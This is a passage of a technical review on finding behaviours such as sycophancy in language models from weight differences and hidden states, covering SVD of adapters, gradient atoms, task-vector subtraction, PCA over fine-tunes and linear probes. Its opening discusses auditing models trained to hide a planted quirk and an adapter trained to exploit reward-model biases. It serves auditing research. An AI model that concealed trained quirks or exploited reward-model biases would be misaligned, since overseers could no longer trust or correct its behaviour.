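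They asked each reduced model 15 questions meant to get it to reveal its quirk. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the quirk, and another model judged whether any was right. The success rate was 85 to 98% for models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38% for models trained on conversations. The best earlier tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested reached 83 to 87% on the document-trained models, so the improvement there looks modest, though that test used a different investigator and gave no access to the starting weights.

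The failures do not refute the hypothesis, because the conversation-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time even before the second round of training, compared with 59% for the document-trained models. Even if the reduction had perfectly undone that round, most of the conversation-trained models would still rarely have confessed.

I think the successes are harder to interpret than they look.

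The documents describe the quirk, so the strongest component may contain knowledge about the quirk rather than the tendency itself, and a test based on confessions can't distinguish the two. The second round of training also included examples of the quirk, so the two adapters don't cleanly separate the quirk from secrecy. Naphade and colleagues regard their hypothesis as unverified. Since the two rounds produced separate adapters, comparing the top direction of their sum with the top direction of each would test it directly.

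They also tried an adapter trained to exploit 52 known biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One bias favours writing whole numbers with a decimal point. This adapter had much higher stable ranks. Keeping one component per matrix revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three revealed three of the 52. When training teaches many things at once, the top component alone may show very little.

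### How SVD mixes two behaviours

Nothing forces behaviours to lie at right angles to one another, as the directions from SVD must. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to agree with users and to give short answers, and the update to one matrix is

ΔW = acᵀ + bdᵀ

Here a is the push towards agreement and b is the push towards brevity. The read directions c and d are at right angles, while a and b are 60 degrees apart. All four vectors have length 1, so a·b = 0.5.

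The write directions of ΔW are the vectors that ΔWΔWᵀ scales without changing their direction. Because c and d are at right angles, ΔWΔWᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, which scales a + b by 1.5 and a − b by 0.5. The top write direction therefore lies midway between agreement and brevity, 30 degrees from each, and holds 75% of the energy. The second lies along the difference between agreement and brevity, so neither write direction is a behaviour that training taught.

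The stable rank of this update is 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Two thoroughly mixed behaviours can therefore produce a value between 1 and 2. Removing the top direction from the hidden states would halve the length of both pushes, so the model might agree less often and write longer answers.

SVD recovers both behaviours only if they are at right angles on both the read and the write side and differ in strength. If they were perpendicular but equally strong, the two singular values would be equal, and any rotation of the pair would be an equally valid SVD. In *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a post about their method, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method assumes SVD gives the right directions and can't handle superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

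### Decomposing the gradients instead

The mixing happens because a delta is a sum over many training examples. If gradient descent trains a matrix on one fixed input x, every step adds some vector times xᵀ, so the total update has rank 1 and its read direction is x. With thousands of examples, SVD is applied only to the sum of their contributions.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, works with the contributions before they are added together. The test model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and answers. For each training example, Rosser computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the adapter's 2.2 million weights would move to fit that example better. A few directions to which the loss is very sensitive would dominate these gradients, so the next step rescales them by an estimate of that sensitivity and compresses each one to 6,800 numbers. Sparse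 dictionary learning then approximates every gradient as a combination of 500 shared directions, called atoms:

gᵢ ≈ αᵢ₁d₁ + αᵢ₂d₂ + … + αᵢ₅₀₀d₅₀₀

A penalty keeps most of the coefficients α at zero, so each example uses only a few atoms. The atoms can lie at any angle to one another. In the example above, the method could in principle recover both a and b, as long as some training examples teach agreement without brevity and others brevity without agreement. A person can also read the list of training examples that use each atom.

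Rosser scored each atom by averaging the cosines between the full gradients of the 20 examples most strongly associated with it. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and most of the rest appear to be noise or broad mixtures. The five best corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories.

Some atoms also change behaviour when added to or subtracted from the weights. Rosser tested five on 100 questions each. One raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and lowered it to zero when applied in the opposite direction. Another lowered the share of answers that requested missing input from 50% to zero, but could only raise it to 55%. A high score is a poor guide to how well an atom steers. The bulleted-list atom scored only 0.103, while the yes/no atom scored 0.647 but raised its behaviour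 by only 12 points.

The method has three drawbacks. It needs the training data, which WeightWatch was designed to work without. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. A penalty ten times weaker gave atoms that each covered about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples, and one ten times stronger set every coefficient to zero. Finally, the gradients show the direction in which each example would push the weights, not how far training moved them, so the atoms don't add up to the delta.

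Rosser's method might also fail to give sycophancy its own atom. The atoms capture kinds of task and format, which Rosser suggests reflects the instruction data. Agreement with a mistaken user could occur in factual questions, feedback on essays and medical advice, so the method might divide it among the atoms for those tasks.

### What one fine-tune cannot separate

If every sycophantic training example is also short, friendly and about geography, the delta contains whatever the model learned about all four properties. No decomposition can identify which part is sycophancy, because the four properties always occur together in the training data. The topic may well be the most prominent of them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow domain creates strong biases in a model's hidden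 states, and that simple tools can identify the domain from them.

Reading the extreme conversations for each direction only partly solves this, since someone still has to decide whether those conversations share agreement, tone or geography. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They trained it only on rank-1 LoRA deltas, but it also worked on higher-rank adapters and, less well, on full fine-tuning. However, the adapter learned to interpret a delta by training on many other fine-tunes whose changes were already known. To separate sycophancy from brevity or geography in the weights, a researcher similarly needs at least one more fine-tune, such as a model trained on equally short, friendly geography answers that correct the user.

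## How do comparisons across several fine-tunes isolate a behaviour?

The simplest comparison uses two fine-tunes that differ only in the behaviour. In the geography example, one model is trained to agree with users and the other to correct them. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's should cancel the topic, brevity and friendliness, and leave the agreement. With a larger collection of fine-tunes, principal component analysis can find the main differences between them even if nobody has recorded which models are sycophantic, but those differences may be unrelated to sycophancy.

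### Task vectors

Both methods treat all the weights of a model as one long vector θ. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this kind of arithmetic for fine-tuned models. They call the weight delta of a whole model a task vector, τ, and build new models by adding a multiple of it to the starting weights:

θ(new) = θ(start) + ατ

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative α moves the weights in the opposite direction. The value of α is chosen by testing on held-out examples.

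In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a multiple of the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original model's weights lowered the share to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts the text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left both numbers at their original values, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

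Negating the task vector doesn't isolate toxicity, because a model trained on toxic comments also learns how people write in comment sections. The negation may remove some of that style too, and a test on Wikipedia text would barely show the loss. As a baseline, Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments from the same source. Subtracting that model's weights from the toxic model's would cancel much of the comment-section style.

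They did use a subtraction of this kind for a different purpose. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, they combined three other task vectors:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

The two vectors in brackets come from training on plain review text without labels. Their difference should contain whatever distinguishes Yelp reviews from Amazon reviews, while anything both runs learned about reviews in general cancels. Using this difference with the small T5 language model raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. The gain was only 0.1 points with the large model, so the results are weak evidence that the subtraction isolates the difference between the sites.

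Why should subtracting weights subtract behaviours at all? For a small enough change, the output f of a network changes almost linearly with its weights:

f(θ + τ) ≈ f(θ) + Jτ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The effect of τ₁ − τ₂ is then about Jτ₁ − Jτ₂, which is the effect of one fine-tune minus the effect of the other. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives related evidence from inside the network. In a model with two task vectors added, the hidden states were approximately the sum of those in two models with one task vector each. Both arguments are approximations, and they get worse as fine-tuning moves the weights further.

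### Subtracting the opposite fine-tune

Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), use subtraction to isolate a behaviour such as sycophancy. They ask a model simple questions with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that requests the behaviour, and again with a system prompt that requests the opposite. They then remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the starting model on each set of answers. The behaviour direction is the difference between the two copies:

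w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

They report that removing this direction from a model's weights can reduce sycophancy.

The advantage over a single task vector is easiest to see by splitting each delta into parts. Let s be what both runs learn, b the push towards the behaviour, and e₊ and e₋ the parts that depend on each run's random choices:

τ₊ = s + b + e₊
τ₋ = s − b + e₋
w = 2b + e₊ − e₋

Suppose s has length 3, b has length 1, each random part has length 2, and all of them are perpendicular. The cosine with b is 1/√14, or 0.27, for τ₊ and 2/√12, or 0.58, for w. Subtraction removes s, the largest part of the delta, but leaves the random parts of both runs. Averaging w over several pairs trained with new seeds reduces these random parts, and after eight pairs the cosine is 2/√5, or 0.89.

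Real adapters may be noisier than this example. Nikolich and colleagues compared two seeds and found a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36 between the deltas. If the seed-dependent parts are perpendicular, the two runs shared only 7 to 36% of each delta's energy, compared with 71% in the example. Training both adapters in a pair with the same seed should help, because they then start from the same random A. The result could still be specific to that A, so averaging over several seeds is still useful.

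Subtraction also keeps every other difference between the two sets of answers. If a model gives longer or warmer answers when a system prompt asks it to flatter people, then w contains length and warmth too. The opposite of sycophancy could be correcting mistakes, being blunt, or disagreeing with users even when they are right. Each choice gives a different w, and only correcting mistakes matches the problem in the running case.

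With LoRA there is a practical trap as well. Subtracting the stored factors and then multiplying gives

(B₊ − B₋)(A₊ − A₋) = B₊A₊ − B₊A₋ − B₋A₊ + B₋A₋

which has two unwanted cross terms and the wrong sign on the last one. The correct difference is B₊A₊ − B₋A₋. Placing B₊ and −B₋ side by side and stacking A₊ on A₋ gives it exactly, as an adapter of up to twice the original rank.

### Principal component analysis over many runs

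Subtraction requires someone to sort the fine-tunes into two groups. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't, and it can handle any number of runs. For n LoRA runs from the same starting model, it works as follows:

1. For each run, multiply out BA for every matrix.
2. Flatten the resulting deltas and join them into one long vector with D entries.
3. Subtract the average of the n vectors from each of them. Call the centred vectors x₁ to xₙ.
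4. Compute the inner product of every pair of centred vectors and enter it in an n × n matrix G.
5. Find the eigenvectors of G, which are the unit vectors a that satisfy Ga = λa for some number λ. The largest λ belongs to the first principal component (PC1), the next largest to PC2, and so on.
6. Map each eigenvector back to weight space: p = (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)/√λ.

The vector p has length 1, and run i has the coordinate √λ·aᵢ along it. A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue λ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Each run is a single point here, unlike in the layer-by-layer analysis by Kaushik and colleagues.

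Multiplying out BA removes the ambiguity in the factors. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) show how much this ambiguity can limit what networks learn from raw factors. They trained networks to predict, from an adapter's weights alone, which facial attributes were present in its training images. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen adapter with an attribute ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Three networks given the raw factors scored between 49 and 61%, while two methods that account for the ambiguity both scored about 90%.

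PCA usually starts from a D × D matrix that records how every pair of coordinates varies together. Paul applied PCA to 18 adapters with about 352 million coordinates each (his methods section gives the number as 14). The full matrix would have 1.2 × 10¹⁷ entries and take up about 500 petabytes. G has 324 entries, only 171 of them distinct. To see why G is enough, let X be the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors, so that G = XXᵀ and the large matrix is XᵀX, apart from a constant. If XXᵀa = λa, multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

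XᵀX(Xᵀa) = λ(Xᵀa)

So Xᵀa is an eigenvector of the large matrix, with the same eigenvalue λ. Its squared length is aᵀXXᵀa = λ, which is why the last step divides by √λ.

For LoRA, a program can compute G without even forming the 352 million coordinates. The inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the sum of the entries in the elementwise product of two r × r matrices, B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ. The program can therefore build a table of inner products between the uncentred deltas from the stored factors. Subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the table's overall average gives G. Han and colleagues use a similar shortcut to compute an adapter's exact SVD without forming the full matrix.

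The n centred vectors add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others. They span at most n − 1 dimensions, so PCA can return at most n − 1 components with any variance, or 17 for Paul's 18 runs. If the runs were independent noise of equal size in a very large space, each component would hold about 1/(n − 1) of the variance, which is 5.9% for 18 runs. PC1 therefore suggests shared structure only if it holds well over 5.9%.

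The entries of each of these eigenvectors also add up to zero, so every principal component is a weighted comparison that adds some runs and subtracts others. The starting weights cancel, so PCA gives the same components for complete fine-tuned weights as for deltas. With two runs, the only possible entries are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so PC1 is the difference between the two runs that contrastive subtraction computes, scaled to length 1.

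Principal components are therefore awkward building blocks for new models. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) considers PCA as a way to compress a large set of task vectors. For a given number of directions, PCA reconstructs the original vectors with the smallest possible squared error. But adding positive multiples of the components can't produce every model that one can build by adding the task vectors. Each component is a comparison between tasks, so adding it strengthens some tasks and weakens others.

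### The first component is whatever varied most

Suppose four fine-tunes differ along only two directions in weight space, which are perpendicular. The coordinate along the first grows with training time, and the coordinate along the second is 1 for sycophantic models and −1 for accurate ones.

| Run | Duration, behaviour | After centring | Inner products with runs 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−3, 1) | 10, −8, 8, −10 |
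| 2 | (8, 1) | (3, 1) | −8, 10, −10, 8 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (−3, −1) | 8, −10, 10, −8 |
| 4 | (8, −1) | (3, −1) | −10, 8, −8, 10 |

The last column contains the matrix G. It has eigenvalue 36 for the eigenvector a = (−½, ½, −½, ½), eigenvalue 4 for (½, ½, −½, −½), and zero for the rest. PC1 therefore compares the long runs with the short ones. Mapping a back gives (1, 0), which is pure duration and accounts for 36/40 = 90% of the variance. PC2 corresponds to behaviour and accounts for the other 10%.

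The sycophantic runs average (5, 1) and the accurate runs average (5, −1). Subtracting the second mean from the first instead gives (0, 2), which contains only the behaviour.

If the durations are 4.5 and 5.5 instead of 2 and 8, the centred duration coordinates are ±0.5, and their squares add up to 1 instead of 36. The squares of the behaviour coordinates still add up to 4, so PC1 becomes behaviour, with 80% of the variance. Sycophancy has the same effect on the weights as before, and only the choice of runs has changed. With durations of 4 and 6, the two variances would be equal, and PC1 could be any mixture of duration and behaviour.

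The first principal component (PC1) is the direction in which the deltas from the chosen runs vary most. Whether it separates two kinds of training, as it does for Paul's two groups of adapters, therefore depends partly on how much else the researcher allowed to vary. PC1 could plausibly reflect training duration instead, because the deltas in Paul's pilot study always grew longer with more training steps. Scaling every delta to length 1 before centring removes differences in size, but not changes in direction as training continues.

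*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a real example of the same ordering. It applies PCA to the outputs of small transformers at many points during training. PC1 correlates strongly with the loss and so tracks the progress of training, while PC2 reflects which of two solutions to the task the model is approaching. The paper notes that PCA of a random walk also produces a smooth PC1 that rises or falls steadily over time. A smooth PC1 across the checkpoints of one run is therefore not evidence that the model was gradually learning a behaviour.

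Large variance in the weights need not mean a large change in behaviour. Kaushik and colleagues prove that PCA of the weight vectors matches PCA of the functions the models compute in an idealised case, where all models start from the same weights and stay close enough for their outputs to change linearly. The match relies on a measure of distance between functions that depends on the starting weights. Even then, this distance includes every change in the function, so a change in punctuation could outweigh a change in how often the model agrees with mistaken users.

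Subtracting group means avoids this problem only when the groups are balanced. If both sycophantic runs had a duration of 8 and both accurate runs a duration of 2, the difference between the means would be (6, 2), and duration would account for 90% of its squared length.

Partial imbalance is easier to handle. Suppose two of three sycophantic runs are long, and two of three accurate runs are short. The group means are (6, 1) and (4, −1), and their difference, (2, 2), is 45 degrees from the behaviour direction. A linear classifier trained by least squares instead finds the combination of coordinates that best predicts the label. Here that combination is (0, 1), the behaviour direction, because the long accurate run and the short sycophantic run show that duration doesn't determine the label.

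### 65,000 fine-tunes of an image model

The largest demonstration of this approach combines PCA with linear classifiers on image models. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an image generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 65,000 times, each time on pictures of one computer-generated person. Each fine-tune is a rank-1 LoRA adapter with about 100,000 numbers, and they call the space of these fine-tunes weights2weights. They flattened the stored factors rather than their products. Different factors can give the same product, but at rank 1 they differ only by a single number that scales one factor up and the other down.

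Dravid and colleagues kept the first 1,000 principal components. Individual components mixed attributes. Moving along PC1 changed a person's age, hair colour and hairstyle together, and moving along PC2 changed gender and skin complexion. So they used the labels of the photographs on which the generated people were based, such as "male" or "bald". For each label, they fitted a least-squares classifier to the 1,000 coordinates and mapped its direction n back to the full weight space. Adding a multiple of n to an adapter's weights produces a new model of the same person with that attribute changed.

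To test whether the person stayed recognisable, a face-recognition network scored the similarity between the faces before and after an edit. For narrower eyes, the similarity was 0.72 with weights2weights, 0.52 with a prompt asking for narrow eyes, and 0.53 with Concept Sliders, a method that trains a separate adapter for each attribute. For gender, the scores were 0.45, 0.39 and 0.33, in the same order. In a study with 25 people, participants preferred the weights2weights edits to Concept Sliders 72% of the time.

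The number of components also affected the result. With only 100 components, a direction for goatees relied on cues such as skin colour. With 10,000, the edit could also change eye colour or clothes. Dravid and colleagues chose 1,000 by looking at the images, and a different attribute might need a different number.

The attribute directions became easier to separate as the number of fine-tunes grew, and the cosines between directions such as "male" and "beard" moved closer to zero. A larger collection contains more people who break the usual pattern, such as men without beards, and a classifier needs those cases to tell the two attributes apart. Dravid and colleagues still list attributes that occur together as a limitation.

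The 65,000 fine-tunes are not all independent, because many share an identity. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapters as Data* that the released collection of 64,974 adapters covers only 9,256 identities, with a median of six adapters each. Dravid and colleagues allowed for this by keeping all the adapters for 100 identities out of training. Grävinghoff and colleagues instead split their data by adapter, and acknowledge that this inflates their classifier scores.

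They mainly ask whether a learned, nonlinear representation works better than the raw weights. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs it, on about 5,700 of the adapters. Using the codes made little difference to editing. A direction for baldness gave comparable results whether they fitted it to the codes or to the weights, even though only 2.5% of the adapters had that label. Directions that ranked held-out adapters more accurately generally produced better edits. Edits for gender and glasses were clear, while an edit for an oval face was barely visible. The linear method therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to editing attributes like these.

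Random changes to the code did less damage than random changes to the weights. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added noise to the weights with a standard deviation of 0.75 times that of the whole collection, most of the images turned into texture. The same relative amount of noise in the code left the people recognisable. This may be due more to the decoder than to the original weights, since the decoder had only learned to produce adapters for faces.

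An autoencoder can also be trained on rank-1 and rank-2 adapters together, but in one experiment its reconstructions of the rank-1 adapters had about 32% more visible error than those of an autoencoder trained on rank 1 alone. PCA can handle adapters of different ranks without an autoencoder, because multiplying out BA already puts them in the same space.

The variance in the codes was spread across many components. The top one held 3.1%, the top ten held 11.9%, and the top 256 held 40.9%. A recognisable attribute can therefore have a usable direction even when no small set of components accounts for most of the variance.

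### How few runs language-model studies have

No published collection of language-model fine-tunes for a single behaviour appears to be nearly this large. Paul's PCA covers 18 adapters, and the contrastive method can work with two. Kaushik and colleagues analysed 500 Mistral adapters, but each learned a different task. AuditBench has only four Llama models for each quirk.

Image models are easier to study in bulk than language models. Dravid and colleagues trained each face adapter in about 220 seconds on a single A100 GPU, so training 65,000 would take roughly 4,000 hours. The attribute labels came with the photographs. Labelling a fine-tune as sycophantic requires running it on many prompts and judging the answers, and the label depends on which kinds of agreement the prompts test.

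Behaviour may also be harder to predict from weights than facial attributes are. Han and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on texts expressing particular emotions. It predicted the emotions with an AUROC of 61%, compared with about 90% for facial attributes in image adapters. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the lower score is a reason not to assume that the results for faces carry over to sycophancy.

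Classifiers trained on a small number of runs are also almost meaningless without held-out tests. A linear classifier can perfectly split 18 points in a space with 352 million dimensions for any assignment of labels, including random ones, as long as no run is an exact combination of the others. Even the 5,700 training adapters were too few for the 79,872 dimensions of the autoencoder's code. Grävinghoff and colleagues note that their classifiers fit the labels exactly and that the data don't determine a unique direction.

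PCA is less prone to this because it doesn't use the labels, but it can still separate groups by luck. With two sycophantic and two accurate runs, a random ordering separates the two groups completely a third of the time. With five runs in each group, the chance is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Paul's preference-trained adapters shared one seed and differed mainly in their data and number of steps, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent runs would.

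The dog and car experiments by Dravid and colleagues suggest that a collection of models doesn't have to be enormous to be useful. They built similar spaces from 120 models of dog breeds and 197 models of car types, and found directions that made a dog bigger or turned a van into a sports car. The evidence is example images, so it is hard to tell how reliably the edits work.

A planned set of runs could be even smaller than Paul's. Suppose a researcher varies agreement, answer length and topic, with two options for each, and trains every combination with two seeds. That takes 16 runs. For each property, the researcher can compare the eight runs that have one option with the eight that have the other. The other two properties are balanced across these groups, so their average effects cancel. To test whether the direction for agreement depends on the setting, the researcher can compute it separately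 from the short-answer and long-answer runs, then compare the cosine between those two directions with the cosine between directions from different seeds.

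## How is a behaviour direction found in hidden states?

Every answer a model gives supplies a data point in hidden-state space, so a researcher can collect thousands of examples from a single model without training it, whereas each data point in weight space requires a whole fine-tune. For sycophancy, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses pairs of short conversations. In one pair, a geography professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany and asks which country the assistant believes it is in. One reply agrees, and the other gives the correct answer, Kyrgyzstan. The researcher runs the model on both conversations and stores the hidden states at a chosen layer and token.

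### Three estimators

The simplest way to get a direction from these states is the difference in means. If μ₁ is the average hidden state for sycophantic replies and μ₀ the average for accurate ones, the direction is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

It ignores how widely the states scatter around the two averages. A logistic-regression probe takes the scatter into account. It estimates the probability that a hidden state h comes from a sycophantic reply as

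p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training chooses the vector w and the number b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for an accurate one. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term keeps w small. The states with p = ½ form a flat boundary, and w stands at right angles to it, which is why w is called the probe normal. Each layer has its own hidden states, so researchers usually fit a separate probe at every layer.

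The third estimator, PCA on paired differences, needs pairs with the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(sycophantic) − hᵢ(accurate)

The subtraction cancels much of what the two members of a pair share, such as the topic. PCA then finds the directions along which the differences vary most.

The direction PCA finds depends on whether the researcher first subtracts the average difference, as is standard in PCA. Suppose the differences for four pairs are (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which is also the difference in means. Without centring, the squares add up to 16 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, so the first component is (1, 0). After centring, the first coordinate is zero for every pair, so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to the average difference. Centring therefore removes what the pairs have in common,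 and PCA then finds only how they differ from one another.

### Why the probe normal can miss the change

The difference in means and the probe normal can also point in quite different directions. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, the class means differ by δ = (1, 0), and both classes have the covariance matrix

C = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Each coordinate then has variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. If both classes are Gaussian, the best linear classifier is Fisher's discriminant:

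w ∝ C⁻¹δ = (1/0.19) · [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]] · (1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.9)

Its cosine with δ is 1/√1.81 = 0.74, so the two directions are 42 degrees apart. With enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction as Fisher's discriminant.

The classifier gives the second coordinate a large weight, even though its average is the same in both classes, because it helps correct the first coordinate. For example, the first coordinate might rise with both agreement and a friendly tone, and the second only with a friendly tone. A friendly but accurate reply would then look sycophantic on the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate would remove most of the effect of tone.

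Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give formulas that show how much this helps. The signal-to-noise ratio of a direction w is

s = w·δ / √(wᵀCw)

and the AUROC, the chance that a random sycophantic reply scores above a random accurate one, is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along the difference in means, s is 1 and the AUROC is 76%. Along (1, −0.9), s is 1/√0.19 = 2.29 and the AUROC is 95%.

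In this example, the direction (1, −0.9) detects sycophancy better than (1, 0) but is worse for steering. Adding (1, 0) to the average accurate state gives exactly the average sycophantic state. Adding (1, −0.9) changes the first coordinate by the same amount but also lowers the second, which is no lower in sycophantic replies than in accurate ones on average. The resulting combination of coordinates is rare in both classes.

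Multiplying the probe normal by the covariance undoes the adjustment: C·(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along δ again. Anyone with a published probe can use this to find which change in hidden states goes with it.

### Detecting and steering in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this trade-off for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They did not test sycophancy. They computed a whole family of directions:

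w ∝ (C + tI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. A small t gives a direction close to Fisher's discriminant, and a very large t gives the difference in means. In the two-coordinate example, t = 1 gives (2, −0.9), whose cosine with δ is 0.91. The added term also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer examples than dimensions, a case in which C alone has no inverse.

For a fair comparison, each direction's steering effect was measured at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best detectors had a t close to the average variance within a class and reached an AUROC of 96 to 98%, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference in means. The best steering directions were much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered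 about as well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best on new kinds of data, while the difference in means steered best. Sycophancy may be an exception to this usual pattern, since the difference in means detected it best and a logistic probe with learned weights for each token steered best.

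However, the sycophantic and accurate replies in these data differ almost only in their last words. Bajwa and Poesio steered with a difference in means averaged over the whole reply, which dilutes the signal. They did not steer with the version that was best at detection, which used only the last token. The exception could therefore come from the choice of tokens.

The angle between the two directions also varies a lot in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlap more. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports lower cosines for rhetorical questions, mostly below 0.7 on one data set and about 0.5 on another. On the second data set, the two directions had similar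 AUROCs but ranked different examples highest.

The ordinary cosine is a rough guide to whether two probes behave alike, because it also counts dimensions in which the data barely vary. Ying and colleagues instead use the covariance T of all the test data, including the gap between the classes:

uᵀTv / √(uᵀTu · vᵀTv)

The weighted measure is the correlation between the scores that the probes u and v give to the same data. In the two-coordinate example it is 0.59, while the ordinary cosine is 0.74. To predict how well a probe would work on a new data set, Ying and colleagues compared it with a probe trained on that data set. The weighted measure accounted for more than 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting they tried, while the ordinary cosine accounted for between 6% and 72%.

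### Choosing the token and the layer

The best tokens to use depend on where in the reply the behaviour shows. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio's last-token probes did best because the replies share a template until the end. For high-stakes conversations, probes that used every token reached 74 to 77% on new data, compared with 69% for last-token probes.

The researcher also has to exclude tokens that reveal the label. In the deception data, a system prompt tells the assistant to be honest or deceptive, so Bajwa and Poesio probed only the reply tokens, which are identical in both versions.

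The chosen layer was the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. For sycophancy this was layer 19 of 32, but adding the direction had the largest effect at layers 6 to 10, so the best layer for detection can be a poor one for steering.

Choosing the layer on the test data would inflate the score. With 50 sycophantic and 50 accurate test examples, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of 32 such probes would average about 62% if they were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation would be smaller.

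### Held-out topics and shuffled labels

A probe trained on geography could rely on something specific to geography, so the test data should cover other topics. Bajwa and Poesio trained their sycophancy probes on cities, translations, companies and general claims, and tested them on arithmetic. The best AUROC fell from 97.6% on held-out facts to 87.9% on arithmetic. This is still a fairly easy test, because the arithmetic conversations use the same template as the training conversations. Three of the five deception probes scored 100% on held-out facts, but none scored above 70.6% on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

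Even on held-out topics, a probe can score well by detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. In 29% of the accurate training replies, the user was right and the assistant agreed. A probe that detected only agreement would tie sycophantic replies with these and rank them above the other 71%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 85.5%. The 97.6% on held-out facts is well above this, but if the arithmetic data contain a similar share of honest agreement, the 87.9% on arithmetic is barely above it. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not separately test whether the probe distinguishes sycophantic from honest agreement.

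Another standard control is to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with shuffled labels. Choosing the layer is included because it can inflate the score. As with classifiers trained on a few fine-tunes, a perfect training score is uninformative when there are more dimensions than examples. On held-out data, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50%. If it consistently scores higher, information is probably leaking from the training set to the test set, for example because copies of the same reply appear in both. The control can detect these copies only if they keep the same label as each other after shuffling.

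Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound such as answer length. It breaks the labels' link with length as well as with sycophancy, so the control score falls to 50% and a probe that detects only length appears sound. As with fine-tunes, detecting the confound requires examples in which length and sycophancy don't go together.

### What a perfect probe score shows

A perfect score on held-out data shows that a linear function of the hidden states can distinguish the two sets of texts, but the model's later layers might not use that direction to produce its answer.

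Bajwa and Poesio's logistic probe for deception, averaged over the reply, had an AUROC of 100% on held-out facts. To test its influence, they added its direction to the hidden states of an honest transcript and asked the model whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. At the highest strength, the logistic direction scored 0.13, while the difference in means, which also had an AUROC of 100%, scored 1.53.

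This test measures the model's judgement of a transcript rather than its own behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probes have a similar limitation, because they were trained on replies from an existing data set. Such a probe can detect sycophancy in text that the model would never have written.

A low score isn't conclusive either, since the information could be at another token or layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

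### Scaling a subspace found by PCA

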